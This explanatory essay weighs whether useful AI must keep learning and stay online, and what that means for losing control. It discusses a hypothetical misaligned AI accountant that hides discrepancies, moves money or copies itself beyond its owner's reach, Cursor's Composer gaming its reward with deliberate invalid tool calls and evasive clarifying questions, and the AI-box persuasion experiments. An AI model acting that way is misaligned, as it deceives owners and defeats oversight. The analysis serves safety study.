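# Whether advanced AI must keep learning and be online, and what that means for the risk of losing control

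## The claim and the background it needs

General-purpose AI systems are software that can do many kinds of work, such as writing programs, summarising documents, answering scientific questions and operating a computer. Most run on a model that stays the same while people use it, and many can reach the internet. People who study AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI, have long disagreed about two restrictions on such systems: stopping them from learning after release, and cutting them off from outside networks. They disagree about whether an advanced system under both restrictions would be useful enough to be worth having, and whether the restrictions would keep it under human control.

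### From training to deployment

A model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights, and they determine how the model responds to its input. The weights are set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, explains that an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the model makes a mistake, so that its performance improves over a very large number of examples. No programmer writes the resulting behaviour as rules, and developers find out what a model will do largely by trying it.

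Deployment is the period when the system does real work, for customers or inside the company that built it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After the freeze, the model learns nothing from its conversations with users, and each conversation starts afresh. The safety tests depend on the freeze because their results apply to the deployed model only while it is the same model that the testers examined.

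A model with fixed weights can still adapt within a single session because it responds to everything in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. This includes the user's instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. A correction near the start of a session can therefore improve the work near the end, but the effect disappears when the session closes. A developer can't solve this simply by keeping one session open for a year. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an unmanaged, growing record makes the relevant parts harder to find, slows the system's responses and weakens the model's attention to what matters.

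An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. The model proposes an action, such as a search or a payment, and the surrounding software carries it out. The result then goes into the context window, and the model proposes the next step. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that agents give people less chance to step in before a failure does damage. Some agents also write notes to files and read them again in later sessions. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests a similar system, whose weights never change but which stores lessons from past work in an external memory. A frozen system carries nothing from one interaction into the next, so this system is not frozen even though its weights are.

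A misaligned system pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. Training can produce such a system without making it malicious or conscious. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and control is very hard or impossible to regain. An agent that wipes a company's records has done serious harm, but if the staff can switch it off and restore a backup, they have not lost control in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. It drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the 2026 incidents in which agents crossed their network limits.

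### An AI accountant

Suppose a wholesale company uses an AI system as its accountant. The system records invoices, matches them against the bank statement, runs the payroll, pays suppliers, prepares the tax return and answers the owner's questions about cash.

In its most restricted form, the system is frozen and isolated. It runs on an office computer with no outside connection. Each morning a clerk loads the ledger, the new invoices and the bank statement, and each evening she takes away a list of proposed payments and types them into the bank's website. The next day the system starts from the same state as the morning before. If she explained on Monday that a certain haulier tends to bill twice for one delivery, she has to explain it again on Tuesday, or add it to a page of instructions she loads every day. When the tax rules change, somebody has to load the new ones.

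Without either restriction, the system remembers what it learned about the haulier. It also looks up the new tax rules, files the return, pays the suppliers through the bank and writes to customers who are late paying. The clerk no longer has to spend her day on this work, and the owner would probably rather pay for this version.

But suppose the system is also slightly misaligned. It aims for books that nobody questions, while the owner wanted books that are correct. On most days the two aims produce the same ledger. When they don't, the restricted accountant conceals a discrepancy, and an auditor may find it. If the unrestricted accountant learns from feedback, each month without a query may reinforce whatever prevented queries. The misaligned aim could also first develop this way, long after the developer's tests. If it is online, the unrestricted accountant can move money. A much more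 capable system might copy itself to a computer that the company does not own, where the owner could no longer switch it off.

### The argument and its reassuring version

The argument that people make about such systems has four steps:

1. To be useful, a general AI system must keep learning during deployment.
2. To be useful, it must also have access to the internet.
3. Learning and access each open routes to loss of control that a frozen, isolated system lacks.
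4. So the AI that people will want is riskier than the AI that they could safely keep.

The conclusion is plausible, but it does not quite follow from the steps above. Learning and access both come in degrees, and the degree that makes a system useful may differ from the degree that makes it dangerous. The accountant might need only a file of notes about suppliers and the ability to fetch tax rules, while the serious worries concern changes to its weights and its power to send money. In that case, the first three steps could each be true under a different reading of "learning" or "access", and the conclusion would still not follow. The argument works only if the steps about usefulness and danger refer to the same kind of learning and the same kind of access.

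The argument also has a smaller gap, because learning and online access can open routes to losing control without raising the overall risk. An AI accountant that keeps learning might learn to hide discrepancies, but it might also stop hiding them once the auditor has corrected it, whereas a frozen one will repeat the fault until the developer supplies a new version. Step 3 counts only the danger that learning and access add, but the conclusion depends on whether they add more than they remove.

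Step 4 also adds the word "safely", which the earlier steps don't support. Step 3 says only that the restricted system has fewer routes to loss of control. The reassuring version of the argument goes further and says that a system that can neither learn after release nor reach the internet has no such routes, so it cannot escape human control. This would be true only if learning and internet access were the only routes. The restricted accountant gives some reason to doubt that, since the clerk carries its output out of the office every evening and people act on it.

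Someone can hold either view without the other. A pessimist may accept all of step 3 and still think the isolated system dangerous. An optimist may accept the reassurance but reject steps 1 and 2. This is the most comfortable position, because it means the system can be frozen and isolated with little loss. Accepting the reassurance along with steps 1 and 2 is the bleakest position for anyone who trusts in restrictions, because it means a safe system exists but hardly anyone has a use for it.

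### Where the two restrictions came from

The proposal to isolate a dangerous AI predates the systems it would now apply to. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI more capable than people, tested the suggestion that developers could keep such an AI on sealed hardware with one text channel to the outside. He played the AI in two private online chats, in March and July, against people who played its gatekeeper and could refuse to release it. He bet $10 on the first chat and $20 on the second, and persuaded both gatekeepers to release the AI. He kept the conversations secret and called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is fair, since there were only two trials, neither had a public record, and a person played the AI.

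Under Yudkowsky's rules for later trials, the AI did not win if the gatekeeper agreed to give it a connection that could only request web pages, because the game was about persuading someone to release the AI outright. But he listed such a connection among the concessions that a real AI could obviously use to escape.

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines a different restriction. It considers an "oracle", an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The paper analyses several methods of controlling an oracle and finds considerable difficulties even with this narrow design.

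The third proposal came in the same year from Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting what he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. A passage reproduced in a later forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, illustrates the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both calculate which action would best achieve some result, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool reports the calculation to a person, who decides what to do. He argued that such a tool, unlike an oracle in a box, has no aims its makers must restrain, and so no reason to deceive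 them.

None of these was mainly a proposal to stop a system from learning. Yudkowsky did raise the point in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he renamed Karnofsky's tool a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", meaning a question-answering system that produces plans and does not rewrite itself. In practice, developers freeze models for more ordinary reasons. *Learning on the Job* lists the drawbacks of changing a deployed model's weights: training requires computing equipment, new lessons may erase old skills, and every update needs a new round of evaluation and safety checks. Only the last of these concerns safety. If the other two became minor, developers would lose much of their present reason for freezing models, whatever anyone thought about control.

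### Necessity, adoption and protection

Disputes about the four steps often mix up three questions: whether a useful system needs these abilities, whether developers will add them anyway, and whether withholding them would prevent harm. Each question needs a different kind of evidence, and answering one does little to answer the others.

Learning and online access are necessary for a task if a system can't do the task without them. To test this for the accountant, we could run the restricted and unrestricted versions on the same company's books and compare the results. The answer would depend largely on the standard used. If the restricted version produces correct accounts but takes up three hours of the clerk's time each day, learning and access are not necessary for the accounts, though they may well be necessary for the product to sell. Karnofsky in effect denied necessity when he answered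 the objection that a tool would have to go out and gather data. He replied that it could work from the data it had and, where more would help, report what to collect and why.

He added that people could let the system skip some of these reviews once experience had shown that they worked as intended. This shows how an ability can be adopted widely without being necessary. For example, the company's owner gets tired of paying someone to retype payments, and a rival firm's accountant already pays its suppliers directly. Each relaxation is small and follows a good record. Developers have already decided in one respect, as *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi et al., 2026) reports that memory features are in wide use, while changes to the weights after deployment are still being researched.

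Karnofsky considered a harsher form of the same worry, that teams competing for power would build agents because agents win. He answered that a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and that security measures should stop people from launching unsafe agents. This seems right about the reckless programmer but fits the accountant less well, because nobody in that story acts recklessly, and it is hard to say which of the owner's small relaxations a security measure should have prevented.

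Withholding an ability from an AI protects people only if it prevents harm that would otherwise occur. It can fail to do this in two ways. The restriction may hold while the harm happens by another route, as when the clerk carries a false ledger to the owner, who relies on it to take out a loan. Or the restriction itself may fail, through a technical fault or because someone with authority lifts it, as Yudkowsky's gatekeepers did. Evidence that the restricted accountant does its job well is irrelevant to both possibilities.

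The answers matter most in combination. If advanced AI doesn't need continued learning or online access but developers will add them anyway, and if withholding them would prevent harm, there is a strong case for a rule that binds every competitor at once, since each would give up little by obeying it. If the abilities are necessary, the same rule would deprive the public of most of what it wanted from the technology. If withholding them prevents little harm, the rule is a poor choice even when developers lose little by following it, because an owner who has stopped the AI accountant from learning and taken it offline may also stop checking the books.

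## What counts as learning after deployment

"Learning" can refer to anything from a chatbot that recalls a user's name to a model that retrains itself on its own work.

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by what changes when they adapt:

- A frozen system treats every request independently, so nothing changes.
- An in-session system builds up information in its context window and loses it when the session ends.
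- A storage-based system also writes to a file, database or other external store, which it can read in later sessions.
- A weight-based system changes its own weights in response to what happens in deployment.

One system can combine several of these. "Frozen" has a stricter meaning in this classification than in the accountant example, because a chatbot that merely responds to earlier turns of a conversation already counts as a continual learner. The looser meaning, under which only changes that outlast the session count as continual learning, suits questions of control better, because lessons lost at the end of each session can't build up over months.

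The weight-based level also includes changes to an agent's architecture, the software that determines how its models and tools fit together. For questions of control, it helps to treat software changes separately from weight changes because a programmer can read a changed program, unlike a changed set of weights.

### One question, two answers

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe all these systems with one piece of notation. At any moment the system has an internal state, z, which may include earlier conversations, stored memories and the weights. Given an input x, the system produces an output y with probability

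p(y | z, x)

which reads "the probability of y, given z and x". After each turn an update rule turns the old state into a new one, using the input, the output and any feedback from outside. In a frozen system z keeps its starting value for ever, so the probabilities depend only on x.

Suppose two wholesalers buy the same AI accountant. At the first firm, the clerk twice corrects it for approving two bills for a single delivery. At the second, a haulier threatens to stop deliveries after a late payment, and the owner tells the accountant to pay hauliers promptly. Later, both firms receive identical bills from the same haulier and ask whether to pay today. To use invented numbers, the first firm's accountant might have a 0.9 probability of advising the firm to check the delivery note, and the second firm's a 0.1 probability. Both firms bought the same product and asked the same question, so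 the difference must come from z. If the accountants had been frozen, these probabilities would have been the same at both firms, though the answers could still have differed because models choose their outputs partly at random.

The copies may then become more different, because each answer affects what happens next. If the second accountant pays a duplicate bill without questioning it, the haulier has less reason to stop sending duplicates.

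It also matters which part of the state holds the lesson. We can write z as (c, m, θ), where c is the content of the context window, m is stored memory and θ is the weights. At the end of a session, c goes back to its starting value, while m and θ carry over. If the clerk's correction is only in c, she will have to repeat it tomorrow. If it is in m and turns out to be wrong, she can open the file and delete it. She can't do that if training has worked it into θ. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly says that a developer can remove a harmful document from a store, but that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. The developer can go back to an older copy of the weights, but that also discards every useful lesson learned since.

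Stored memory can hold habits as well as facts. The accountant's notes might include a fact, such as "this haulier sometimes bills twice", but the accountant could also write "do not trouble the owner with queries under £500", which would change its conduct in every later session. Storage-based learning can therefore alter what Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, without any change to the weights.

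### What makes one update riskier than another

Levels of learning differ in which part of the system changes. The risk also depends on who chooses what the system learns, how much that learning can change the system, whether people can read what it has learned, and how many copies receive it.

The clerk might choose which of her corrections the accountant keeps. The developer might train the accountant on corrections from all of the developer's customers. Or the accountant might decide for itself which episodes to learn from, which would make its learning autonomous. An agent that decides what to write in its own notes already does this in a modest way. Autonomous learning is much harder when it means changing the model's weights. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Transformer for its January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* that existing methods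 still depend on people to prepare the training data. A system that learned as people do would have to gather its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve, without overwriting what it knew. Liu said nobody has shown this yet.

A bounded update can move the system only a limited total distance from the version that the developer tested. Limiting each update separately is not enough, because a thousand updates that each move the weights by at most one unit could together move them by a thousand units. The total stays bounded if each update first pulls the weights a tenth of the way back towards the tested version and then moves them by at most one unit. If the distance is now d, the next distance is at most 0.9d + 1, so a system that starts at the tested version never gets more than 10 units away. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend a related design, the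 contractive update rule, because it makes a system's long-run behaviour easier to predict. They also suggest limiting how much experience a system may accumulate, and pausing or reversing its learning when it becomes unpredictable. However, a bound is useful only if its measure of distance reflects the changes that matter, and a small change in the weights might still alter how the accountant handles a very large payment.

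People can read notes stored in plain English, but they may not if there are too many. Some research systems instead compress documents into long lists of numbers, which are about as opaque as the model's weights even though they are stored outside the model.

Finally, a developer can keep each customer's lessons separate or feed them all into one shared model. If the lessons are separate, a bad habit stays at one firm, but the developer soon has thousands of slightly different versions to check. A shared model leaves only one version to check, but any bad habit the check misses reaches every customer at once. It isn't obvious which is safer. I expect separation to limit the damage from ordinary mistakes, but a shared version gives an expert tester a much better chance of finding a rare and serious fault.

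### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers rarely update weights during deployment, in large part because of catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. Researchers first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer reports that it persists in large language models, with some evidence that it gets worse as they grow.

The same weights in a network contribute to many skills. When the developer trains the accountant on new payroll rules, the training algorithm changes the weights to reduce errors on payroll, without measuring the errors this causes on invoices. Earlier training had already brought the weights close to good values for invoices, so most large changes to them make the accountant worse at invoices.

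Developers can partly remedy this by mixing old examples in with the new ones, so that errors on invoices count again. They can also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for changing a recipe but can't conveniently turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual, however many notes are added.

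Google researchers have tried to build the remedy into the model itself. Their Titans design attaches a small memory module to a larger model that stays frozen. The module updates its own weights when something unexpected happens. Their later Nested Learning method gives a model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that new information doesn't immediately disturb the old. A model built this way, HOPE, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but Liu thought it was probably just forgetting "a little bit less". HOPE was also small, with at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google did not test whether it could learn new skills in real settings.

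This makes weight updates not worthwhile for most products. Transformer overstates the problem in saying that developers must retrain a model on everything it has already learned whenever they update it, since the same article describes remedies that avoid full retraining. But those remedies work best for small changes. A 2026 column in the Indian newspaper Mint speculates that safety concerns are probably all that stops AI companies from releasing models that keep learning. Forgetting seems to be reason enough on its own, although the two overlap, because the weights that new learning may overwrite also hold the model's safety training.

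### A model that writes its own training notes

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), from MIT, describes the best-known attempt to have a language model direct its own weight updates. In their method, SEAL, the model writes its own training material, called a self-edit, and training with a reward improves the material it writes. They compare this to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam because the rewritten notes are easier to learn from.

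In their main experiment the aim is to get the facts in a short passage into a model's weights, so that it can answer questions without seeing the passage. The passages and questions come from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension collection, and the model, Qwen2.5-7B, has about 7 billion weights. Training works as follows:

1. The researchers show the model a passage and ask it to list the passage's implications. The list is the self-edit.
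2. They train a temporary version of the model on that list, using LoRA.
3. The temporary version answers questions about the passage without the text in front of it, and its score measures how useful the list was.
4. The researchers repeat this for five lists on each of 50 passages and keep the best list for each passage.
5. They train the original model to write lists like those 50 winners, and then run the whole procedure once more with a new batch.

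In the inner loop, training on the self-edit changes the weights from θ to θ′. In the outer loop, the self-edit earns a reward of 1 if θ′ performs better than θ, and 0 otherwise. For the SQuAD passages, only the best of the five lists gets the reward. Training then makes rewarded self-edits more likely. The reward depends on the current weights as well as the text of the edit, because notes that help one version of a model may be useless to a later version that already knows their content. Zweiger and colleagues therefore generate and score new self-edits with the current model in each round.

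They then tested the method on 200 new passages, with 974 questions in total. In one test the model learned each passage separately, and in the other it learned all 200 in a single training run. One of the comparisons used notes generated by GPT-4.1, a larger model made by OpenAI.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
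| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, without reward training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage did almost nothing, which supports the idea that the form of the training material matters. On single passages, SEAL beat the notes from GPT-4.1 by only 0.7 percentage points, or about seven questions out of 974. An appendix also shows that a better prompt could do as much as the reward. The untrained model scored 49.3% when asked for a long list of implications and 49.4% when asked to rewrite the passage in several ways, both above SEAL's headline result. Reward training still helped on top of the better prompts, raising the rewriting version to 55.6%. Two rounds of it added between 2.5 and 11.4 points across the five prompts.

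A second experiment used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The model chose from a menu of ways to multiply the examples, such as rotating or flipping the grids, and set the speed and length of its own training, rather than writing notes. A model with a billion weights produced five self-edits for each of eight test puzzles. With SEAL, 72.5% of the 40 self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% without reward training. The model got none right when it saw the examples but did not train on them.

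The 72.5% is a share of self-edits, but the Mint column reports it as a small model going from solving no puzzles to solving over 70% of them. The researchers also chose the eight puzzles because the model could solve them with the best settings people had found, which scored 100%. The result shows that a small model can learn to choose sensible training settings from a list, but it doesn't show much about how well the model would handle puzzles in general.

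Zweiger and colleagues report that when they applied one self-edit after another, performance on earlier passages gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. SEAL has no mechanism to prevent this. Scoring a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and testing a model, and one round on 50 passages took about six hours on two high-end processors. The method also needs a set of questions with known answers for every passage, which an accountant reading a new tax rule wouldn't have. In the terms used above, SEAL's model chooses how to learn, but people choose what it learns and how to score the result.

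### Where the boundaries fall

Some ways of changing a model after release don't count as continual learning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. If the wholesaler's owner orders a fine-tune on last year's ledgers, the accountant changes once, because a person decided that it should. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude both fine-tuning and new versions released by a developer, because in neither case does the model adapt to experience continuously and by itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the difference with an invented coding assistant called CodeBot. At present, CodeBot's developer would collect feedback for months, train a second version, test it and release it. If CodeBot learned continually, its weights would change while people were using it, as they accepted or rejected its suggestions.

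A system that redesigns itself can change its learning procedure or the software around the model, which goes further than updating weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program. In both studies, though, the model supplies only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure applies them. SEAL's model could choose settings for faster training but could not replace the training procedure.

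Products are often harder to classify than research methods, though a chatbot with memory is fairly easy. It keeps notes about the user in a separate database and its weights stay the same, so its learning is storage-based, usually private to one user and deletable. If a chatbot only looks things up in documents that the company's staff maintain, the staff are doing the learning.

Coding agents are harder to classify when they keep instruction files, which describe how to work on a project, and skill files, which hold reusable procedures. If a programmer writes "run the tests before saving changes", the agent is following an instruction. If the agent adds the same line after a failed release, it has learned something. The two files may be identical, so we have to know who wrote them and why before we can classify the system. When a team stores such a file with its shared code, every colleague's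 agent also gets the lesson. If the agent writes a skill file that contains a program, it has changed its software as well as its notes.

The clearest commercial example of weight updates is Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from users' sessions with the current version. It converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and runs tests to catch any serious decline. If the results are good, it releases the new version. In a comparison on live traffic, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, published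 without a margin of error.

The post also reports two cases of reward gaming, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Composer does much of its work through tool calls, which are requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid penalties on difficult tasks by deliberately making invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

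Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users complain when the work is bad. This is true of faults that users can see, but a clarifying question looks reasonable to the person who receives it. The company caught that problem through its own monitoring.

It seems right to call this weight-based continual learning, because what users do determines how Composer's weights change, and no customer or programmer has to order each update. The weights still stay fixed during any one session, and Cursor tests each version before release, so the old sequence of training, freezing, testing and deploying remains. The learning is shared among users, and Cursor, not Composer, decides what counts as success. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would give it several diverging models to test.

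A laboratory that ships a new version every few weeks, each trained on conversations with the last, is doing something similar at a slower pace. Cursor has also continued to release numbered versions, including Composer 2.5 in May 2026. If the laboratory used no deployment data, its models would change without learning from their use. Even with that data, I would call its products a series of frozen systems. In practice, a few weeks give people time to examine a version and refuse to release it, while five hours leave little time for anything except automated tests.

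In the last case, a group learns even though none of its members does. Suppose a hundred frozen agents can all read and write on one message board. One agent finds a way around an obstacle and posts it before its session ends. Another agent starts work later, reads the post and uses the trick. If we treat the second agent as the system, its state z began at the usual starting value and the post was part of its input x. If we treat the whole group as the system, the board is part of z, and the group has storage-based learning that no individual agent has. The group is the better choice for questions of control because its behaviour is what changes over time. Its operator could undo the learning by wiping the board, unless an agent had copied the posts elsewhere.

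## Whether useful general systems must keep learning

The best-known argument for the first claim, that a general AI system must keep learning to be useful, comes from Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on which AI researchers often appear. By June 2025, he estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce the podcast by tidying transcripts, choosing clips to post online and drafting essays with him. These tasks are short and both start and end with text, so they ought to suit a language model. He rated the results five out of ten, and was most bothered that the models did not improve with practice.

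### Patel's argument

Spread over several posts, his reasoning comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human workers are valuable mainly because they improve on the job.
2. Notes and long context windows don't replace that improvement.
3. Frequent new releases don't replace it either.
4. So AI systems won't do whole jobs as well as people until they learn continually.

Patel supports the first premise with the example of his human editors. They became very good by noticing small things about what his audience liked and adjusting their work, without anyone designing a training course for each part of the job. He thinks this kind of learning matters more than raw intelligence.

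He defends the second with an analogy. Suppose a student tries to play the saxophone, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played either, reads the notes and tries. However good the notes become, Patel says, nobody will learn the saxophone this way. He grants that models adapt within a session. When he drafts an essay with one, its early suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph and shows it the result, the next suggestion is often good. That improvement is lost when the session ends. Summaries of past work help only partly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can compress a long session into a summary, but Patel found that it would then undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August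 2026, Patel still held that systems limited to writing text files from one session to the next can't match people at whole jobs.

The third premise appears in Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies train models before release in specific skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel accepts that this is sensible for common tools, since one round of training serves every customer. His counterexample is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. At a dinner, an AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. But her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and its next small task is also specific to that laboratory. Patel argues that building a training procedure for each task would cost more than it saved.

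The conclusion is narrower than step 1. Patel expects systems without continual learning to automate many tasks, and he estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would handle his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts and emailing people for missing invoices, and even odds that by 2032 one would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. His forecast therefore puts something very like the AI accountant four years before human-like learning.

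### Whether learning is the bottleneck

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that most useful tasks had a different bottleneck. At programming, the systems of mid-2025 couldn't match a person given three hours, which Greenblatt attributed mostly to confusion and poor handling of long sequences of actions. A person learns little on the job in three hours. Later progress supports him. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored its author's January forecasts, including one about the length of software task that models can complete half the time. By early March, that forecast looked too cautious. Models had taken on longer work without first gaining anything like an employee's ability to learn.

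Greenblatt also questioned whether the missing ability is a separate kind of ability. He suggested that people at work mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust. An AI could do the same through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, but current systems do it worse for two reasons. They are poor at judging their own work in a way that stays accurate once they are trained on those judgements, and they learn less from each example. If the AI accountant pays a haulier twice, it must first recognise the mistake, and then learn from one case a lesson that might otherwise take hundreds. Both abilities come in degrees and are improving. For Patel's podcast tasks, Greenblatt thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, if somebody made it an easy-to-use product feature.

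This weakens the first premise without refuting it. Once a system can handle the difficult parts of a job, a larger share of its remaining mistakes comes from not knowing the particular workplace. A brilliant new accountant, for example, is held back less by a lack of accounting skill than by not knowing which customers always pay late.

### Notes in place of weight changes

In February 2026 Patel interviewed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and asked when an AI would have the taste and judgement that a video editor acquires in six months. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) offered to bet that Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, could do most of the job's tasks if it had the same six months and the same amount of human attention as a new editor, and built up extensive notes on preferences and trade-offs. He thought it would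 still need continual human supervision for the time being.

That contradicts the second premise, at least for most of the job. But neither man says he has tried it, and under the bet, the remaining tasks could still be the ones for which Patel pays a human editor.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, had something closer to evidence. He reported the same month that when he gave Opus 4.6 a complex project, it looked through his earlier projects for similar problems. It found that an obscure preparation step had caused trouble with a dataset two months before, and it allowed for this in the new plan. A human engineer might learn this over weeks of work. Ball concluded that this was a kind of learning on the job and that it didn't require a new model design.

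His example comes from programming, where the work itself leaves a detailed written record. In the interview, Patel had asked whether models are good at coding partly because the code acts as an enormous set of notes. Mowshowitz thought the comparison was reasonable and replied that people in other fields could start writing things down too. The clerk can easily write "check the delivery note when this haulier bills us" for the AI accountant. She may find it much harder to write down how she knows that the owner is in no mood to hear about a small discrepancy.

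The saxophone analogy also makes notes look worse than they are. Playing is largely a physical skill, and each of Patel's students starts with none of it. A language model starts with far more training than any employee. It is closer to an experienced saxophonist who joins a different band every night and reads the previous player's notes on the arrangements. She would manage fairly well, and would struggle only if the style were too unfamiliar for her to understand the notes. Claude Code's mistake after the summary shows that a summary can lose the reason for a decision, but a better summary might have kept it.

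Mowshowitz and Ball still agree with Patel that a system doing a whole job has to carry something over from one session to the next. They disagree with him about whether the weights must change, and rely on stored memory instead. The disagreement matters for control because stored notes are much easier to correct than weights.

### New releases in place of learning on the job

Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI, made the argument for fixed weights that comes closest to defending a frozen system. While a model reads, it stores intermediate results for the text it has processed and uses them to produce the next word. Hammond described this store as a fast, temporary substitute for changing the weights, because the model behaves somewhat as if it had been trained on what it has just read. He argued that continual learning may add little to this as long as companies release a better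 model every few months. Avoiding continual learning would also avoid the privacy problem of models permanently absorbing users' data.

A model can hold a lot of information in its context window. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a window of 128,000 tokens to a 300-page book that the model can recall perfectly. In Patel's experience with essays, a few examples in the window can be enough to change a model's style.

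Mowshowitz adds a practical objection to changing the weights for one user. If a company trains its knowledge into one model, it must repeat the work when a better model comes out, or stay a model behind. Notes can move to the new model the same day. Patel's ratings also suggest that new releases can make models more useful without learning from the user. He rated his tools five out of ten in June 2025, and by February 2026 he was giving models seven out of ten for picking clips. One user's casual ratings are weak evidence, but the models had changed over those eight months, and he had not found a way to teach them.

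Patel answers that a new release can improve a model's general ability to recognise cells without teaching it how the biologist's laboratory stains its slides. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, has replied that a large group of AI agents could overcome this by managing its own training. The group would identify the skills it lacked, create exercises to teach them and update the model. It might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies at work it could still learn faster than a person.

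Suppose a person learns a task from 500 cases and the system needs 500,000. If 10,000 copies are doing the task, each needs to meet only 50 cases for the group to reach that total. Pooling cases works well for reading invoices, which thousands of firms do in much the same way, but badly for one haulier's habit of billing twice, which may come up three times a year at a single firm. Kokotajlo recognises this limit and gives the example of winning a war, which no group can practise in 1,000 different wars.

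*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, by nathom, presents a more general version of Patel's objection. It argues that frequent retraining improves a model's understanding of how the world works, but the model's record of what is happening now exists only in its context window. On this view, retraining may produce very strong coding agents without automating whole jobs.

This is a sound objection to relying on releases alone. But Patel rejects notes and releases one at a time, while his opponents would use both. New releases would supply the skills that many workplaces share, and notes would supply the facts of one workplace. If the two together did what neither could do alone, his second and third premises could both be true and his conclusion still false. To defend the conclusion, he would have to show that some skills are both specific to one workplace and impossible to put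 into notes. The biologist's skill at reading her own slides might be one, though a few dozen labelled examples in the context window might be enough to convey it, which would be fairly easy to test.

### Inventing a new field

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that a language model with fixed weights can't build a substantially new field of knowledge, however long its context window and however good its notes. He asks the reader to imagine a data centre full of human geniuses, sealed for the equivalent of 100 years. He expects that whoever opened it would find new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He doesn't expect this of a data centre full of language models that only read and write text.

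His main thought experiment uses linear algebra, the branch of mathematics that deals with matrices (grids of numbers). Suppose a developer trains a model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then puts several textbooks on the subject into the context window and asks hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, though he notes that nobody has run the experiment.

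The prediction rests on how transformers, the design behind most language models, work. A transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token, and a layer can use results only from the layers below it, whether those results concern the current token or earlier ones. Suppose that understanding eigenvectors, an advanced topic in the textbook, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A model that didn't learn these ideas in training can't draw on them from its weights, so it has to build the whole chain of ideas within one pass through the stack, and then build it again for the next token. A human student who works on the same page for weeks still remembers what she learned the week before.

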